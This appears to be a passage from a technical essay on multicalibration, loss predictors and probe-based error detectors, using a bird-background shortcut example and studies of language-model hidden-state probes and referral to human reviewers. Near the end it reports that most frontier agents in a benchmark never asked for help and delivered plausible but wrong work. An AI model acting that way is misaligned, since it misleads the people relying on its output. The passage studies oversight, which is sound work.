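A developer might respond by training a loss predictor, a second model that estimates the first model's error on each input. The first model already provides such an estimate, because if it predicts that the label is 1 with probability p, and that probability is correct, its expected squared loss is p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues define a loss predictor's advantage as the reduction in mean squared error from using its estimate instead of p(1 − p).

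They prove that finding an advantage is equivalent to finding a multicalibration violation. For a class F of loss predictors,

½ · (best advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error for C ≤ √(best advantage in F′).

For each loss predictor f in F, the auditor class C contains the function (f − p(1 − p)) · (1 − 2p). The class F′ contains F and all blends of F's members with the model's own estimate.

The proof rests on one identity:

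(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

The left side is the error in the model's own loss estimate, and the right side is the residual times a number that depends only on the output. Let δ be the difference between the loss predictor's estimate and the model's own. The advantage is then

2E[δ(1 − 2p)(y − p)] − E[δ²].

If the advantage is A, the first term must be at least A, so δ(1 − 2p) is a witness with a violation of at least A/2. Conversely, if δ(1 − 2p) has a violation of β, adding βδ to the model's own estimate gives an advantage of at least β². The arithmetic is the same as in the correction algorithm, with the loss in place of the label.

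A loss predictor's advantage reveals the same kind of violation that an auditor with the same information could find. This is a violation of ordinary calibration if the loss predictor receives only the output, and of multicalibration if it also receives the input or a representation. Some networks, such as the image segmentation model Segment Anything, have one head for the prediction and another for the expected loss, and both read the same internal representation. In a classifier with these two heads, if the loss head has a clear advantage at the end of training, the prediction head still has a correctable error. Gollakota and colleagues note that the loss head may still help during training by revealing where multicalibration fails.

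Experiments on two tabular datasets, one about credit card defaults and one about bank marketing, tested this relationship. Six kinds of model were trained on each dataset, along with four kinds of loss predictor that received the inputs and the models' outputs. Loss predictors had a larger advantage over models with a higher calibration error on their worst group. For poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, the advantage was also larger on the groups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible on every group. The experiments did not test shortcuts or hidden representations.

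### What a loss predictor gains in the bird example

The background model's own loss estimate is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for every photograph. Its actual loss is 0.0025 when the bird and background agree and 0.9025 when they don't, which averages 0.0475 on both backgrounds. A loss predictor that receives only the background feature a can therefore do no better than predict 0.0475 for every photograph, so its advantage over the model's own estimate is zero.

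A loss predictor that also receives the causal feature c can predict both losses exactly. Its advantage equals the variance of the loss, 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.9², or about 0.038. The matching witness also has a violation of 0.038, which lies between the theorem's limits of 0.019 and 0.196.

A linear loss predictor misses the failure even when it has c. The loss is high where a and c disagree, which is an exclusive-or, so the best linear estimate in this symmetric example is again the constant 0.0475. But a linear auditor finds the failure easily, because c correlates with the residuals. This is consistent with the theorem because the auditor that matches a linear loss predictor includes the factor 1 − 2p, which is −0.9 for water scenes and 0.9 for land scenes. A developer whose linear error detector finds nothing should therefore still run a linear audit. Fitting a separate detector for each predicted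 label also solves the problem, since the loss among water scenes depends only on the bird.

The factor 1 − 2p is also zero at an output of 0.5. The squared loss there is 0.25 whatever the label is, so no loss predictor can improve on the model's own estimate of its loss, however badly calibrated the model is. This hardly matters for confident errors, because at an output of 0.95 the factor has a size of 0.9 and only a tenth of the violation is lost. It also hardly matters for asking for help, because a system that asks when uncertain would refer the inputs at 0.5 anyway.

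### Referring uncertain cases to a person

Suppose a system refers a photograph to a person whenever the model's confidence is below 0.9, and that the person is always right. The background model's confidence is always 0.95, so the system never refers a photograph. The table compares other triggers for referral on 1,000 photographs with a water background, 50 of which show landbirds. Any trigger that needs a quota has one of 140 photographs.

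| Trigger | Referred | Landbirds caught | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence below 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Nothing more |
| Error detector trained on the background | 140 | About 7 | Labelled data |
| Random choice | 140 | About 7 | Reviewers' time |
| Confidence below 0.9 after correction with a 90% reliable signal of the bird | 140 | 45 | Labelled data, and the signal for every photograph |
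| Membership in S | 50 | 50 | Someone or something that recognises both bird and background |

The error detector does no better than chance because it estimates a 5% risk for every photograph. The same holds for any trigger that uses only a model's representation, if the model already makes the best prediction from that representation, because the model's output then gives the error rate among inputs that share it.

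The fourth row shows a benefit of correction that classification accuracy does not reflect. The corrected model still misclassifies all 50 landbirds, but its confidence on 45 of them is only 0.68, so a system that can ask for help refers them to a person and avoids those errors. Its confidence on the other five is 0.994, so the system does not refer them.

Rescaling the confidence would achieve none of this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares models that can abstain with an ideal one that first answers the inputs it is most likely to get right. With a perfect ordering, the background model could answer 95% of photographs without error. In practice its accuracy is 95% however many photographs it answers, because it gives them all the same confidence. Rabanser and Papernot show that calibration methods that only stretch or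 compress the scores rarely change their order, and that closing the gap with the ideal model takes methods that use richer features.

A referral system can also make a neglected group relatively worse off. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen accuracy gaps, because models are often most uncertain about under-represented groups. A shortcut-failure group is also under-represented, but the model's predictions for it are confident, so the system sends other cases to reviewers instead.

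### Why a clean audit is not reassuring

A developer may audit the representation and find no violation, then train an error detector on the same representation and find no advantage. The theorem shows that these two checks are nearly equivalent for matching classes, so the second result adds little independent evidence.

Neither result is evidence that the model is right on S. An audit that uses only the background would be as likely to come out clean in the hypothetical world where the exceptions are due to chance as in the shortcut world, so a clean result should not change a developer's odds between the two.

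Uncertainty can still help reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut when labels are available. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) estimate a model's uncertainty and use it to weight the examples that the model misclassifies in a labelled calibration set. They then retrain the classifier without group labels and report better accuracy on neglected groups. Their method uses the labels to find the wrong predictions, whereas a trigger on new inputs has to predict which ones are wrong without labels.

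### Error detectors that read a language model's hidden states

Many recent error detectors are probes on a language model's hidden states (its internal representations). Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The closest test of the shortcut problem is by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may wrongly answer that Obama was born there. To identify such errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output changed. They attributed an error to a learned association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

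On LLaMA-3-8B, the results for these errors were much worse than for other errors:

| Detector | AUROC, errors from associations | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The hidden states carry some information that the answer's probability lacks, but too little to be a dependable trigger for asking for help. Errors from associations made up 16% of all errors and about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, so they may be more common in ordinary use than in the full dataset.

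Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on errors that didn't come from associations, it refused 82% of new questions that would lead to errors of that type. But it refused only 28% of questions that would lead to errors from associations, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it would have answered correctly. Training on errors from associations raised the 28% to 33%.

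In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on invented biographies in which a surname determined attributes such as birthplace with probability ρ, so ρ controlled the strength of the shortcut. As ρ rose, every type of detector they tested, including linear probes, became less accurate. Training models to refuse questions about unknown people also worked less well, and larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, did no better.

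The existing models GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 were more confident and more consistent when the subjects of the question and of the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For two smaller models with accessible hidden states, most detectors were barely better than chance on the questions where this overlap was highest. This evidence is weaker than the biography experiment, because questions with high overlap may differ in other ways.

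In their theoretical model, such confidence can be well calibrated. In one region of the inputs, the shortcut matches the label 99% of the time, and the trained model's output approaches the equivalent of a 99% probability. That is the correct average for the region, but the output doesn't distinguish the 1% of cases where the shortcut and the label disagree.

### What happens to these detectors when the data shift

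A probe can also fail because it learned its own shortcut. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were reliable, then tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. The table gives results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means the detector rejects the worst answers first, and 0 means it performs at chance.

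| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Top-layer probe | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, all with different tasks | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |

The last column doesn't change because the answer's probability needs no training. The choice of layer mattered little on familiar data but a lot after a shift, so a developer who tests only on familiar data could easily choose the worse probe. For long answers, scored for factual consistency, every method was close to chance after a shift, and the answer's probability was uninformative even without a shift.

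Probes trained from scratch on the new data still worked well, so the hidden states still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed. This resembles a shortcut that stops working after an audit, and the remedy in both cases is to collect new labels from the new population.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studied a case closer to referral. Two open-weight models judged whether programs they had written were correct, and detectors predicted whether each verdict was right. A probe on gpt-oss-20b had an AUROC of 0.83 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.48 on another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, switching benchmarks in the same way reduced the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.48.

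Changing the programming language did less damage. The Qwen probe fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while a probe restricted to six directions that control the verdict fell only to 0.73. Campos and colleagues found those directions by copying parts of the hidden state from one program's run into another's and checking whether the verdict changed. Restricting the probe this way gave no significant advantage on gpt-oss. In some layers of that model, the copied directions controlled the verdict in more than 90% of cases but predicted its correctness barely better than chance in a new language.

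The detectors mostly identified problems on which the judge was unreliable. For ranking verdicts on the same problem, the Qwen probes' AUROC was only about 0.62 after a change of language. A trigger built on these detectors would refer difficult problems but miss many isolated errors on problems the model usually judges well.

Average scores can hide this weakness. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe predicts whether a student model that can question a teacher will solve mathematics problems. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probability, is 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. A trigger that gives every bird photograph a 95% chance of a correct prediction has a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks better, but it provides no basis for asking for help on one photograph rather than another.

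These studies read hidden states only from models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Larger current models may encode more of the causal features, so the scores may not apply to them. But the limit on what a trigger can learn from a representation does not depend on the model's size.

### What better help-seeking costs

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that most of the frontier agents it tested never asked for help and delivered plausible but wrong work. Asking too often is also a failure, so the benchmark scores agents on both the share of their questions that were needed and the share of needed questions they asked. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its results, including in new domains.

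This is more promising than fitting a trigger to a fixed representation, because training the whole model can change what it represents. It still requires training cases where someone knows help was needed. If the shortcut never fails in those cases, the reward does not favor using the bird's features over the shortcut.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured the consequences of a weak uncertainty signal in a task where models place pieces and can ask a human helper questions. The models asked more questions when they were more uncertain. But hedging whenever uncertainty was above its median would have caught 57–68% of wrong placements and also flagged 41–48% of correct ones.

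*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) points out that asking a person is often expensive but reliable, which the usual approach of considering only the agent's own confidence ignores. One use of a limited budget is to send reviewers a random sample of the cases where the model is confident. In the bird example, 59 randomly chosen water scenes give a 95% chance of including at least one landbird. If the shortcut failed in 1% of cases, it would take 299 scenes for the same chance of including a failure.

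Random referral catches few errors, but it samples every group at the same rate, including groups that nobody has thought of. Reviewers need to look at what the errors have in common, because the 5% error rate they find will match the model's stated error rate. Among 120 photographs split evenly between the two backgrounds, they would find about six errors. All the errors would have a mismatched background and all the correct predictions a matching one, which would reveal the shortcut. An audit with a new feature can then use the reviewers' labels.

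Naming a group makes referral far more efficient only if someone can identify its members among new inputs, which is hard for S. An expert or a second model could supply the missing feature, but would have to be consulted on every confident case in which it might disagree.

### What a developer may claim after a clean audit

Suppose the audit of the bird classifier used α = 0.01, with an allowance for sampling error included. It tested each of several camera locations, all of which supply at least a fifth of the photographs in each band, and linear functions of the last-layer representation. A defensible statement would be:

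On photographs collected in the same way as the audit sample, "waterbird" predictions with 95% confidence are wrong between 3% and 7% of the time. At each listed camera location, they are wrong at most 15% of the time. The audit found no violation above 0.01 for linear functions of the network's last-layer representation. It sets no comparable limit for other groups, so the predictions for a group making up 7% of the total could all be wrong. Error detectors that use only this representation do not rule out such a group. These figures may not hold if the mix of birds and backgrounds changes.

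The developer could not also claim that the system asks for help whenever it is likely to be wrong. That claim would need evidence from outside the representation, such as a random sample of confident predictions for which reviewers recorded both the bird and the background.
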